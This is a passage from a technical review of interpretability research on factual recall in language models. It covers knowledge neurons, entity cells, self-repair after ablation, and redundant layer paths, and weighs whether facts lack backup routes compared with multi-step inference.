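where P′ is the rate at which the probability changes with the activation. The formula moves the neuron gradually from off (t = 0) to its normal activation (t = 1) and adds up the changes in probability along the way. Dai and colleagues approximated the integral in 20 steps.

If only neuron i changes, the integral equals P(āᵢ) − P(0), the drop in the answer's probability when that neuron alone is set to zero. A neuron that raises the probability of "Dublin" from 0.45 to 0.60 would score 0.15. But BERT has 36,864 neurons, so applying the formula literally to nine wordings of a fact would take about 6.6 million passes through the network. Dai and colleagues report an average of only 13.3 seconds per fact, so their program presumably scaled many neurons together. The scores of those neurons would then add up to the drop from zeroing all of them, and one neuron's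 score may not match the effect of masking it alone.

A neuron can also score highly because it helps with grammar or common phrases. To filter out such neurons, Dai and colleagues compared several wordings of each fact. For each wording they selected the neurons that scored more than a fifth of the highest score, then kept only those that recurred in most wordings. They adjusted the required share of wordings for each relation, such as "capital of", until the average was two to five neurons per fact. The overall average of 4.13 therefore reflects their settings and does not measure how many neurons a fact needs.

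The selected neurons were fairly specific. Pairs of facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, and pairs with different relations shared 0.09. The two neurons for Ireland's capital responded strongly to a sentence that called Dublin the country's capital and largest city, but hardly at all to a tourist text that mentioned both Ireland and Dublin.

Zeroing a fact's neurons lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29 per cent on average. Zeroing a similar number of neurons chosen for their high activation lowered it by only 1.5 per cent. The fact's neurons clearly matter more, but a 29 per cent cut would lower the probability of "Dublin" from 0.60 to about 0.43, and at most one other answer could then be more probable.

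Dai and colleagues also tried to erase whole relations by zeroing the output weights of the 20 neurons that recurred most often across a relation's facts. For people's citizenship, BERT's perplexity rose from 28.0 to 38.3, and its perplexity on other relations rose by 4 per cent. Guessing uniformly from BERT's vocabulary would give a perplexity of about 29,000, so the model still had a good deal of information about the answer.

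In another experiment, they tried to replace facts by subtracting the old answer's word vector from the neurons' output weights and adding eight times the new answer's vector. The new answer became BERT's first choice in 34 per cent of cases, compared with none when they edited random neurons. This shows that the neurons can strongly influence the answer, but not that they held the old one, because writing a large new signal into an active neuron could have this effect whatever the neuron did before.

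### The same method applied to grammar

The method meant to find where BERT stores facts gives similar results on a task that requires no facts. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied it to sentences such as "Carl cures those horses", in which "those" has to agree with a plural noun. The method picked out one neuron for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those". These neurons were in the same upper layers as the neurons for facts and scored in the same range on measures of localisation. If the method found where facts are stored, its results should presumably have been different for this task.

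Zeroing the plural neuron made plural words such as "these", "both" and "several" less likely. It had the same effect on "scattered", which can describe a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting", but usually comes before a plural one. Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together and not a rule of grammar. They argue that MLP neurons in general store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge.

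That conclusion depends partly on what counts as knowledge. A model could store both facts and grammatical habits in individual neurons, so finding the same kind of neuron for grammar doesn't refute localised storage. The size of the effect is a stronger objection to the claim that a few neurons hold a fact. Zeroing the number neurons changed which determiner BERT preferred in at most 5.2 per cent of sentences. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation in which editing knowledge neurons produced the intended new answer between 1.7 and 47.9 per cent of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

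They also tested a more powerful editing method, ROME, which changes the weights of an MLP block. After they edited GPT-2 XL to complete "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", it still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". Similarly, a model edited to recommend a lawyer for a toothache still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". An intervention can therefore change the answer to one wording while leaving the original information available through another.

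### Zeroing knowledge neurons in GPT-2

Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, tested the method on a different model, GPT-2 small, and only on the last of its 12 layers. For each of 20 factual prompts, Balogh zeroed the 20 neurons with the highest attribution. The probability of the correct answer rose in 17 cases, hardly changed in two, and fell in one. On average, it rose by 8 percentage points.

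Balogh's explanation is that these neurons steer the model's general choice of words. Many of them push towards common words such as "the" and "and", so removing them gives more weight to the fact, which earlier parts of the model have supplied. For the prompt "In 1969, astronauts landed on the", the vector entering the last MLP block already favours "moon". A group of five neurons then shifts the prediction towards "the", and the rest of the block shifts it back to "moon".

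Many of the same neurons also ranked highly across different prompts. Of the 27 neurons in the layer that Balogh had identified as part of this general machinery, an average of 7.3 appeared in each prompt's top 20, compared with 0.18 expected by chance. Eight of them were in the top 20 for at least 16 of the 20 prompts. A neuron that stored only the capital of France should not rank highly for a question about chemistry.

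This result is hard to reconcile with the attribution method. By the formula as written, a positive score means that zeroing that neuron alone makes the correct answer less likely. If all 20 neurons had positive scores, removing them together could make the answer more likely only if they interacted strongly. The mismatch could also arise because the calculation scaled many neurons at once, or because the ranking included neurons with large negative scores.

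However, the test does not overturn the findings in BERT. Dai and colleagues kept only the neurons that recurred across different wordings of the same fact, about four per fact, to exclude general-purpose neurons like those Balogh found. The test used the top 20 neurons for a single prompt, without that filter. Balogh leaves open whether the neurons in BERT store facts.

In a smaller test, Balogh copied the 20 neurons' activations from one country's prompt to another's, to see whether the model would then give the first country's capital. It did not for any of the five pairs, and that capital's probability changed by less than 0.02 percentage points. Balogh calls this test illustrative because there were so few pairs.

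A larger experiment with 160 factual prompts supports this. Balogh added up the contributions of the last layer's other neurons (about 3,040), starting with the largest, and checked whether they could produce the answer without the rest of the model. The correct token reached the top ten for only 18 prompts. Most of these were phrases with few possible endings, such as "300,000 km per", which the neurons completed with "second". For the capital of France, "Paris" ranked 6,092nd. The last MLP block seems to adjust answers that come from elsewhere in the model. The facts could still depend on particular neurons in earlier layers, which these tests did not examine.

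### Entity cells

In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for entity cells, which are neurons tied to a person, place or other named thing rather than to a single fact. Their main results come from Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers and about 530,000 neurons.

They gave the model prompts that mention the same entity in connection with different attributes, such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and recorded every neuron's activation at the last token of the name. Some neurons are always more active than others, so they first standardised the activations. If a neuron's activation is a, and its mean and standard deviation over 399 unrelated prompts are μ and σ, then

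z = (a − μ)/(σ + ε),

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The stability score for an entity is

S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z + ε),

with the mean and standard deviation taken over the prompts about that entity. The score is high if the neuron responds to the name both strongly and consistently. For example, a neuron with z-values of 9, 10 and 11 scores eight times as high as one with values of 2, 10 and 18, although both have the same mean. Because the formula squares the mean, a neuron that is consistently less active than usual can also score highly.

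For each of 200 popular entities, Yona and colleagues took the highest-scoring neuron in the whole model. For 99 per cent of the entities, this neuron was in the first six layers (0 to 5). The two exceptions were "Power" and "Saw", whose names are also ordinary words.

A high score may be a coincidence, especially with only two prompts per entity, which Yona and colleagues list as a limitation. A neuron with z-values of 3.00 and 3.01 scores about fifteen times as high as one with values of 10 and 12. Among half a million neurons, some will have two values that close by chance. The case for entity cells therefore depends on what happened when the researchers changed the neurons' activations.

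To test whether recall depends on a cell, the researchers multiplied its activation by factors ranging from 1, which changes nothing, down to −3. They scored recall of facts about the entity on a scale where 1 is the intact model's performance and 0 is its performance when an unfamiliar name replaces the entity's. With Barack Obama's cell multiplied by −3, recall about Obama fell to 0.123, while recall about Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. For 131 of the 200 cells, scaling the activation substantially reduced recall about the cell's own entity without disrupting the model.

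They then tested whether activating a single neuron is enough to make the model recall facts about the entity. They replaced the name in a question with X, as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and set the model's internal vector at X to an average over many entities. They then set one neuron to a value based on its activation for the real name. They counted the model as correct if the first token of the right answer was among its five most likely next tokens.

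The model correctly answered 109 of the 262 questions about the 131 entities when given the entity's real name. Activating the entity's own neuron recovered 63.3 per cent of these 109 answers. The average vector alone recovered 1.8 per cent, as did activating another entity's neuron. Using up to five neurons per entity instead of one made almost no difference.

### How much the entity-cell tests show

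These experiments are good evidence that some single neurons write vectors that later layers treat as a particular entity, but weaker evidence that masking such a neuron would make the model forget the entity. Setting the activation to zero removes the neuron's contribution. Multiplying it by −3 also adds three times the opposite of that contribution, so the total change is four times as large.

Suppose one neuron supplies a quarter of the signal for "Obama" and other neurons supply the rest. Zeroing it leaves 75 per cent of the signal, whereas multiplying its activation by −3 cancels the signal. The multiplication would make the neuron look indispensable even though the model could still recognise Obama without it. The figure of 131 cells comes from a test that included negative multipliers, so it doesn't show how many entities the model would stop recognising under ordinary masking.

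The injection test has a similar weakness. Yona and colleagues tried multiplying the difference between the cell's value for the entity and its average value by nine factors between 1 and 200, and reported the best result for each entity. They acknowledge that this may be optimistic. A neuron amplified 200 times may produce an answer that it could not produce at its usual strength. The wrong-cell control shows that amplifying an arbitrary entity cell is not enough, but the comparison is fully fair only if the best of the nine results was also used for the wrong cells.

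Some neurons on the published list may respond to a word as much as to an entity. Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid have the same top neuron, as do Japan and the Empire of Japan, and Troy and Helen of Troy. The names in each pair end in the same word, and the researchers measured activations at the end of the name. Comparing Obama with Trump can't test for this, because their names end differently. A stricter control for Madrid's neuron would be to mask it and ask about the football club.

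But the cells respond to more than spelling. The same neuron ranked first for most misspellings and variants of "Barack Obama", for both "FBI" and the agency's full name, and for "Paris" written in several scripts. These results suggest that an entity cell responds to different forms of an entity's name, even if it doesn't always distinguish between entities with similar names.

The results may not extend to obscure entities. The sample consisted mainly of countries, cities, famous people and well-known titles, and even within this sample the method worked better for more popular entities. The first six layers of Qwen2.5-7B have about 114,000 neurons, far fewer than the number of people, places and works with Wikipedia articles, so those layers can't have a separate neuron for each one.

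Other models also show these effects, but more weakly. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained further from Qwen2.5-7B's weights, so it is unsurprising that the two models had the same top neuron for 190 of the 200 entities. In the Instruct model, 123 entities passed the suppression test. The table compares Qwen2.5-7B with models from other families, allowing up to five neurons per entity in the injection test.

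| Model | Entities (of 200) that passed the suppression test | Of those, passed the injection test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

In Llama and Mistral, only 5 of the 200 entities passed both tests. OLMo did better, but in the OLMo example, suppressing the target entity's cell also lowered recall about the control entity. Qwen3-8B, a later model in the same family, also had its top neurons mostly in early layers, though Yona and colleagues describe the causal evidence as weaker. Entity cells with strong effects may be common only in some models.

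### The neurons behind athletes' sports

In an earlier project, *Fact Finding* (2023), Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for neurons that combine the parts of a name and found a much messier arrangement. They tried to explain how a language model recalls which sport an athlete plays. They chose athletes whose names consist of two tokens, such as Michael Jordan, and reduced the relevant part of the model to five MLP layers (layers 2 to 6). These layers identified the sport from the first name and surname as baseball, basketball or American football with 86 per cent accuracy.

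The model can't solve this task by adding up separate evidence from the first name and the surname. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan play basketball, but that doesn't mean someone called Michael Duncan does. If a neuron's input were the sum of a first-name score and a surname score, the inputs for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would add up to the same total as those for Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. A neuron that responded to both real players would therefore have to respond to at least one of the made-up names.

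The team considered two solutions. The first, single-step detokenization, uses neurons that respond only when both tokens are present. One such neuron could compute

max(0, M + J − 1),

where M is 1 if the first name is Michael and J is 1 if the surname is Jordan. The result is 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 for any other combination. Each of these neurons would then write everything the model knows about the athlete. To allow for superposition, the team assumed that each athlete would have several such neurons, and that a neuron could serve several athletes.

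In the second solution, called hash and lookup, early layers turn each full name into a nearly unique pattern, so that the pattern for Michael Jordan no longer resembles the one for Michael Smith. Neurons in later layers look up facts from those patterns. One neuron might respond to the patterns of all basketball players, and another to those of everyone who played for a Chicago team. Different facts about Jordan could therefore depend on different neurons.

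Single-step detokenization failed several tests. Blocking communication between the MLP layers reduced performance substantially, though it should have done little harm if each neuron worked directly from the two tokens. The team also ablated neurons one at a time and measured the effect on nine facts about Michael Jordan. If the same neurons supplied all the facts, a neuron that mattered for one should have mattered for the others. But the correlations between the effects on different facts were very low, except between the year he joined the NBA and the year of an Olympics he played in.

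A third test asked where the model combined the two tokens. For any neuron, one can calculate

E(Michael Jordan) − E(other first name, Jordan) − E(Michael, other surname) + E(neither name),

where E is the average activation. The result is zero if the neuron just adds up evidence from the two tokens, and positive if it responds specifically to the combination. Among the neurons that directly affected the answer, the neuron's own activation function typically accounted for only about 23 per cent of this quantity. Most of the combining had already happened in earlier layers.

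The strict version of hash and lookup also failed. If early layers only scrambled names, the athlete's sport should not be readable from them, and they should respond the same way to famous and unknown names. But a simple classifier could read the sport from the early layers with gradually increasing accuracy, and MLP blocks produced larger outputs for known names. A looser version, in which early layers mostly separate the names but also begin to identify the sport, fits the evidence better. The team found this looser version extremely hard to test, and judged that they had "mostly failed" to reverse-engineer the mechanism.

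The researchers found one interpretable neuron, in layer 5, which usually responded more to baseball players than to other athletes. Replacing its activation with its average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284, and setting it to zero raised the loss to 0.559. If the loss is the usual average of −log P, the typical probability of the right answer fell from about 85 per cent to 75 per cent in the first case and 57 per cent in the second. Even the neuron with the clearest connection to the answer was therefore one contributor among several. It contributed to the answer for many players, and it also responded to unrelated text such as the word "External" in "External links".

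The nine-fact test is hard to reconcile with a dominant entity cell for Michael Jordan. If one neuron in those layers had a large effect on all nine facts, the correlations would have been high. But the team replaced activations with averages, a milder intervention than multiplying them by −3, and studied a different model. Other neurons may also have compensated for the masked one. The two projects' findings are compatible if entity cells are prominent in some models and one of several contributors in others.

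### Identifying an entity and storing a fact

A neuron can be necessary for recalling a fact without storing it. To answer "Where was Barack Obama born?", the model must identify who the name refers to, then retrieve his birthplace. Masking a neuron used at either stage could produce the same wrong answer. Asking the model several questions after masking each neuron can distinguish these cases, as the table shows for neurons that no others can replace.

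| What the masked neuron does | Obama's birthplace | Obama's wife | Trump's wife |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies Obama | Lost | Lost | Kept |
| Stores the fact about Obama's wife | Kept | Lost | Kept |
| Helps to retrieve anyone's wife | Kept | Lost | Lost |

The entity cells in Qwen2.5-7B look most like the first row. They are in early layers, they respond to different forms of the same name, and Yona and colleagues describe them as giving access to facts that are distributed through the model. But the large-scale test used only two questions per entity, so it can't show that a cell affects everything the model knows about its entity. Some of BERT's knowledge neurons may belong in the third row, since facts with the same relation often shared them.

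A model may also have a separate signal for whether it can recall facts about an entity. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used sparse autoencoders to find directions in a model's activations that indicate this. Interfering with such a signal might stop the model from answering even if the facts remained in its weights.

This distinction also affects any comparison between recall and inference. Answering a question about Obama requires the model to identify him, whereas a puzzle about wugs and daxes involves no known entity. Masking could therefore lower recall scores more than inference scores by disrupting the model's ability to identify names, even if the facts are stored redundantly. An experimenter could check for this by asking several questions about each entity under every mask. If masking disrupts identification, the model should tend to lose all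 its answers about an entity under the same masks.

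## Does a model have more than one route to the same fact?

Masking a neuron may leave an answer intact because the neuron never contributed to it, or because other components made up for the loss. In the second case, which researchers call self-repair, later components change their output after an ablation and restore part of what the model lost. Self-repair is a problem for the hypothesis, which requires facts to have no backup.

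### Backup heads and the hydra effect

*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) first reported self-repair, in a study of how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". It identified three attention heads, called name movers, that copy "Mary" to the end of the sentence. It measured the model's preference for "Mary" as the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A logit is a token's score before the model converts all the scores into probabilities. Knocking out all three heads should have removed most of this difference, but reduced it by only 5 per cent.

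Eight other heads made up for the loss. Before the knockout, four of them already closely resembled name movers, while one mainly copied the wrong name. The paper's tentative explanation is that dropout during training made the model robust to missing parts.

Factual recall shows the same effect as copying a name from the prompt. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of one layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts, then measured each remaining layer's direct effect, the amount its own output adds to the answer's logit.

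Ablating attention layer 18, for example, made attention layer 20 contribute more. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the logit of the model's leading answer, also lowered it less once the layer that supported the answer was ablated. In the middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit.

The Chinchilla model showed self-repair although it was trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for self-repair, but it may still have contributed in GPT-2. McGrath and colleagues suggest, explicitly as conjecture, that training itself sometimes breaks components, which would favour networks that can work without them.

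### Spare parts and released brakes

If ablating a component lowers the answer's logit by less than expected, that doesn't always mean the model has a second route to the answer. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to the logit, and a later neuron responds to the head's output by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The neuron has only stopped subtracting, though the result looks as if something had replaced 70 per cent of the head's contribution.

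In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single attention heads in several models on ordinary text. They define self-repair as the difference between a head's direct effect on a logit and the actual drop in that logit when the head is removed. For example, if a head has a direct effect of 0.5 logits and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3.

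Normalisation can produce such a result without any other component changing its output. Before a model computes its logits, it divides the residual vector by a number S that grows with the vector's length. Ablating a head usually shortens the vector, so S falls to a smaller value S′ and every remaining contribution is scaled up. If D is the head's direct effect, and the replacement output adds nothing to the answer, the logit changes by

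(S/S′ − 1) × logit − (S/S′) × D.

If the original logit is 15, D = 0.5 and S/S′ = 1.02, the change is 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. A 2 per cent change in scale therefore hides more than half of the head's contribution.

Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that normalisation offsets 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average. The offset also depends on how the head is ablated. They tested one head in a small model on the tokens where it mattered most. Zeroing the head's output shrank the normalisation scale on all of these tokens, while replacing it with the head's output on other text shrank the scale on 91 per cent of them. Masking with zeros may therefore make a model look more redundant than it is.

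Weaker suppression also explains part of the original name-mover result. Two heads in GPT-2 small lower the scores of names that the model is already about to predict, and they lower them less when the name movers are removed. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39 per cent of the self-repair in that task to these two heads.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that all self-repair works roughly like this. They asked four models whether factual statements were true or false, and in each model they found one or two neurons that carried slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict. They then varied the signal λ in these core neurons from 1 (intact) through 0 (no information about the verdict) to −1 (the signal for the opposite verdict), and measured how much each later component contributed.

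A backup that switches on only in an emergency should contribute nothing until most of the signal has gone. Instead, the contributions changed steadily, following

E(λ) = own + γλ,

where "own" and γ are constants for each component. This relationship was statistically reliable for 68 of 81 later components, of which 52 had a negative γ and so contributed more as the signal weakened. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that ablation doesn't recruit anything, because the opposition was there all along.

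But a straight line doesn't rule out a backup route. With own = 2 and γ = −2, a component contributes nothing in the intact model and 2 when the signal is missing (λ = 0), as a useful backup would. Redundancy depends on whether the contribution is positive at λ = 0. Also, the 81 components were selected because they write or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the sample may have missed other kinds of backup.

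*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) separates the two effects in GPT-2 XL and finds that, at least in that model, weaker suppression explains only part of the repair. With ten heads ablated, total repair was 0.97 logits. Remaining components that contributed more to the answer accounted for 0.51 logits, and weaker suppression and normalisation accounted for the rest. With twenty or more heads ablated, the extra contributions were at least twice as large as the effect of weaker suppression.

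### Why ablating one component at a time can mislead

Self-repair makes the main component look unimportant when an experimenter ablates it, because a backup compensates for its loss. If the experimenter ablates only the backup, it looks unimportant too, because the main component is still working.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured this in the name-mover task. Ablating the three name movers lowered the model's preference for the right name by 0.28 logits, from 2.57. Ablating them together with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as ablating each group separately and adding up the losses, so the separate tests would underestimate the heads' joint importance by almost half.

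One proposed method for finding backups measures each candidate's effect twice, once in the intact model and once with the main components already removed. A backup's effect grows between the two tests, whereas an irrelevant component's stays near zero. Ranking heads by this growth placed a known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94 per cent of the time. Ranking them by ordinary single ablations did so 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

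The ranking no longer identified the backups when the test began by removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage at similar depths. The backups therefore respond to the loss of the name movers in particular rather than to damage in general.

Zeroing BERT's knowledge neurons, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 29 per cent on average, may likewise have understated what those neurons do. Single ablations can still be useful because, as Rushing and Nanda point out, a few components matter far more than the rest and often rank highest even when their effect is greatly underestimated. They also found that repair varies greatly from one token to the next, and sometimes exceeds the ablated head's original contribution. An average over many prompts can therefore hide facts that have no backup.

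### Two paths to Angela Merkel's mother tongue

Ablation shows what happens when a route is missing, but to show that a second route exists, researchers have to find a set of components that can produce the answer without the usual ones. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) did this with whole layers in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B.

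One of their prompts is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which the model completes with "German". They follow the vectors at the name's positions as each layer adds information. Attention carries information from these vectors to later positions, and the answer appears at the last position.

The first step is to find the earliest layer after which the model could stop processing the name. Locking copies the name's vectors after a given layer into all later layers, so those layers can't develop them further. If the model still answers "German", the locked vectors already contain enough information for that answer. In the example, this first happens at layer 9.

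The next operation, isolating a path, tests which earlier layers the model needs. The name's vectors pass only through a chosen set of layers, each feeding its output directly into the next. At every skipped layer, the experimenters insert vectors from the prompt "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is". Any information that leaks from a skipped layer to the rest of the sentence is therefore about Gates and favours "English".

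Testing every combination of layers would take too long, so at each step a greedy search makes the longest jump that preserves the answer. Jumping from the initial vectors to layer 5 makes the model answer "English", so the search rejects that jump. A jump to layer 4 works, and from there the search can jump to layer 8. It continues until locking the latest output is enough to produce "German".

The result is the primary path. To find an alternative, Hochman and colleagues repeated the search without requiring it to end by the layer that locking identified. They did this for 2,000 prompts per model, all of which the intact model answered correctly. The table gives the averages. Path lengths count the initial vectors as one step, and layer numbers start from 0.

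| | Llama 3.1 8B, primary | Llama 3.1 8B, alternative | Qwen3 8B, primary | Qwen3 8B, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path length | 5.91 | 9.47 | 7.97 | 10.47 |
| Layer where the path ends | 4.61 | 13.93 | 7.97 | 18.06 |
| Layers skipped | 0.7 | 6.46 | 2.0 | 10.4 |

The search found a path different from the primary one for 80.1 per cent of facts in Llama and 82.7 per cent in Qwen. These alternative paths were longer and ended much deeper in the network. In Llama, the primary paths were less scattered than the paper's title suggests, as only a third of them skipped any layer, compared with 79 per cent in Qwen.

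In about a third of prompts, the early part of the primary path also worked when joined to the late part of the alternative. This kind of redundancy is more useful because the model may still produce the answer when the end of the primary path and the start of the alternative are both damaged.

### How separate the paths are

Two paths count as different if they differ in even one layer, so the figures of 80.1 and 82.7 per cent don't mean that most facts have two routes with nothing in common. The paths also cover only the name's positions in the prompt, and every layer still processes the other words. Both paths depend on later components to extract the language from Merkel's vectors and produce the answer, so masking those components could disable both.

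A path also does more than deliver a finished result. When Hochman and colleagues gave the later layers only the final vectors from a primary path, and replaced everything earlier with vectors for the other person, Llama failed on 44.5 per cent of prompts and Qwen on 56.1 per cent. Other positions in the sentence must often use the name's vectors before the path is complete.

A more basic doubt, which the authors raise, is whether the model uses the deeper layers for this purpose in an undisturbed run, or whether the alternative paths are "degenerate remnants of the training process". The experiment shows that information can arrive when it is forced along an unusual route. A backup route that works only when an experimenter redirects the vectors would not protect a fact from masking.

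The position of the alternative paths also depends on the method. When the researchers supplied the skipped layers with the latest vectors for the right person instead of vectors for someone else, the alternative paths in Llama ended at layer 17.7 on average, rather than 13.9, but their length hardly changed. A greedy search misses many combinations, so there may be more paths than it found.

### Different components for different questions

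The form of the question may also affect which components a model uses. A model can name the capital of France by answering an open question, filling in a blank or choosing from a list. Elhelo and colleagues looked for separate components for each format, using the masks whose controls were described earlier.

Masking the selected components should make the model fail on one fact in one format without harming anything else. Their activations should also be enough to restore the answer when meaningless letters replace the country's name, and the selection should be as small as possible.

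In OLMo-2-7B, turning off the components selected for official languages lowered accuracy on those facts by up to 89 per cent but hardly affected anything else. Restoring the components' activations when the country's name was missing recovered 69 to 102 per cent of the accuracy lost by its absence. Gemma-2-27B showed a similar pattern on two kinds of fact, with losses of 10 to 93 per cent on the target and at most 2 per cent elsewhere.

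The sets for different formats had no components in common, because the researchers barred each new mask from using components that an earlier one had selected. When they removed this rule, the sets for two formats still shared only 5 per cent of the neurons that either contained, on average. Random sets from the same layers would share 0.4 per cent, so there may be a small common core.

Elhelo and colleagues argue that this rules out a single store of facts with separate machinery for reading it in each format. Damage to the machinery would affect every fact in that format, and damage to the store would affect the fact in every format. But they trained the masks to avoid both kinds of damage. If an answer needed both a shared store and format-specific components, the training would have steered the masks away from the store. The experiment shows that format-specific components exist and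 matter, but it doesn't rule out shared ones.

Evidence from training doesn't have this problem. The researchers tested 105 saved versions of OLMo-3-7B from its training. In 48 per cent of 1,031 cases, a fact that the model could already produce in one format was not available in another format it had begun to handle. The model counted as handling a format if it could retrieve only a quarter of the facts in it, so some failures may reflect weak command of the format. Even so, learning a fact in one format doesn't guarantee that a model can use it in another.

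These sets are not spare copies in the sense the hypothesis requires. If masking the set for open questions makes the model fail on an open question, the intact set for multiple choice has not compensated for the loss. Elhelo and colleagues make the same distinction and leave open how many interchangeable sets a fact has within one format. A mask trained to do as much damage as possible may even have included both a route and its backup.

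### Recall by way of written reasoning

Chain of thought may let a model use these other sets of components after all. Elhelo and colleagues turned off the components for a fact in one format, then asked for the answer either directly or after written reasoning. On questions about which country a landmark is in, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy fell as follows.

| Components turned off | Direct answer | After chain of thought |
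|---|---|---|
| Those for the format of the question | 20–72% | 12–30% |
| Those for the most damaging other format | at most 8% | 11–31% |

When the model wrote out its reasoning, it relied less on the components for the question's own format and more on those for other formats. One would expect this if the model states the fact in another form as it writes and then uses what it has written. The other models and kinds of fact showed the same pattern.

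Some of the contrast may come from the experiment's design. The researchers trained the masks to disrupt direct answers, so the masks would tend to disrupt written reasoning less. In the second row, they also chose whichever other format did the most harm for each fact, which exaggerates the loss, possibly more for long generated texts because they have more chances to go wrong. But neither problem easily explains why written reasoning would make the model less vulnerable to one kind of damage and more vulnerable to another.

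The result also complicates comparisons between recall and inference. If a test of factual recall lets the model write before answering, the model may have more routes to the fact than it would when asked directly. Experimenters who mask neurons should therefore hold constant both the question format and whether the model may reason in writing.

### Why the best place to edit may be somewhere else

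Hochman and colleagues summarise *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) as finding that facts can be edited successfully at particular places in a model, but that the most effective places often differ from those that localisation methods identify. If a fact were stored in one place, that would be the natural place to edit it.

Multi-step retrieval is one possible explanation. Suppose layer 2 supplies most of the information about Merkel's language, and layer 5 turns it into a form that later components can read. Patching might identify layer 2 as the source, but an editor could still make the model answer "French" by changing layer 5, because the information from layer 2 has to pass through it. Hochman and colleagues propose that successful edits often change a necessary step rather than the stored fact. They didn't test this explanation with edits of their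 own.

For the same reason, a successful edit is weak evidence that a fact was stored where the edit was made. Some edits work for one wording but not another. Elhelo and colleagues found that models use different components for open and multiple-choice questions, so an edit that works for open questions could also leave the old answer in place for multiple choice.

### A narrow entry with several routes behind it

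The evidence for several routes concerns paths through layers, so it is compatible with single neurons, such as entity cells, having large effects on recall. Each layer of Llama 3.1 8B contains 14,336 neurons, so a path through five layers could depend on one neuron or on thousands. Finding a second path doesn't show that the neurons in the first path have substitutes.

A fact could also have a narrow entry point followed by several routes. Suppose one neuron has to identify Merkel before any of three separate ten-neuron routes can supply her language. If each neuron has a 0.1 chance of being masked, the entry neuron stays unmasked with probability 0.9 and at least one route stays intact with probability 0.72, so the model can still recall the fact with probability 0.65. Adding more routes could raise this to at most 0.9. Deliberately masking the entry neuron prevents recall every time, while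 random masks hit that neuron only one time in ten.

Nobody has yet shown that most facts are arranged like this. Entity cells had their clearest effects in Qwen2.5-7B and rarely passed the same tests in Llama 3.1 8B, where alternative paths are common. Hochman and colleagues also tried to recover the full name of the person or thing by inserting the vectors along each path into a prompt that asks the model for a description. They succeeded for only 12.9 per cent of primary paths in Llama and 9.1 per cent in Qwen. Recall may therefore often happen without an explicit step that identifies the name, though the method could have missed such a step.

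One could test whether an entity cell is a shared entry point by suppressing it and repeating the search for paths in the same model. If it is, the primary and alternative paths should both fail. If only the primary path fails, the cell belongs to one route among several.

### Whether redundant facts can still be fragile

Later layers can largely restore an ablated layer's contribution to a factual answer, and most of the facts that Hochman and colleagues tested had a second path through the network. This evidence doesn't support Caiado and Hahsler's explanation of their results, that reasoning is redundant but factual recall is not. However, the facts tested were all ones the model knew, and obscure facts may have fewer routes.

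This kind of redundancy gives limited protection against random masking. Suppose a primary path needs five layers, an alternative needs eight, and each layer still works with probability 0.9. The primary path survives with probability 0.59 and the alternative with probability 0.43. If they shared no layers, at least one would survive with probability 0.77. If each layer worked with probability 0.5 instead, that figure would fall to 0.04, barely above the 0.03 for the primary path alone. Paths that share layers would usually do worse, and heavy masking also damages the components responsible for self-repair.

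Recall could therefore still fail before multi-step inference does, but not because facts generally lack alternative routes. Which fails first would depend on how many routes each ability has, how long those routes are and how many components they share, so inference has to be examined in the same way.

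## Is multi-step inference carried by a few components or by many?

If the hypothesis is right, multi-step inference has more spare routes than factual recall. In the simplest case, a question with one intermediate result, researchers have found small groups of neurons that each contribute to a particular step. When a model writes out a longer solution, no single neuron seems to matter much. This seems to fit the hypothesis better, but neurons can matter little on average even if they can't replace one another.

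### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in 2024, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could reach this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it could have memorised a direct link from Dallas to Austin. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) found signs of both.

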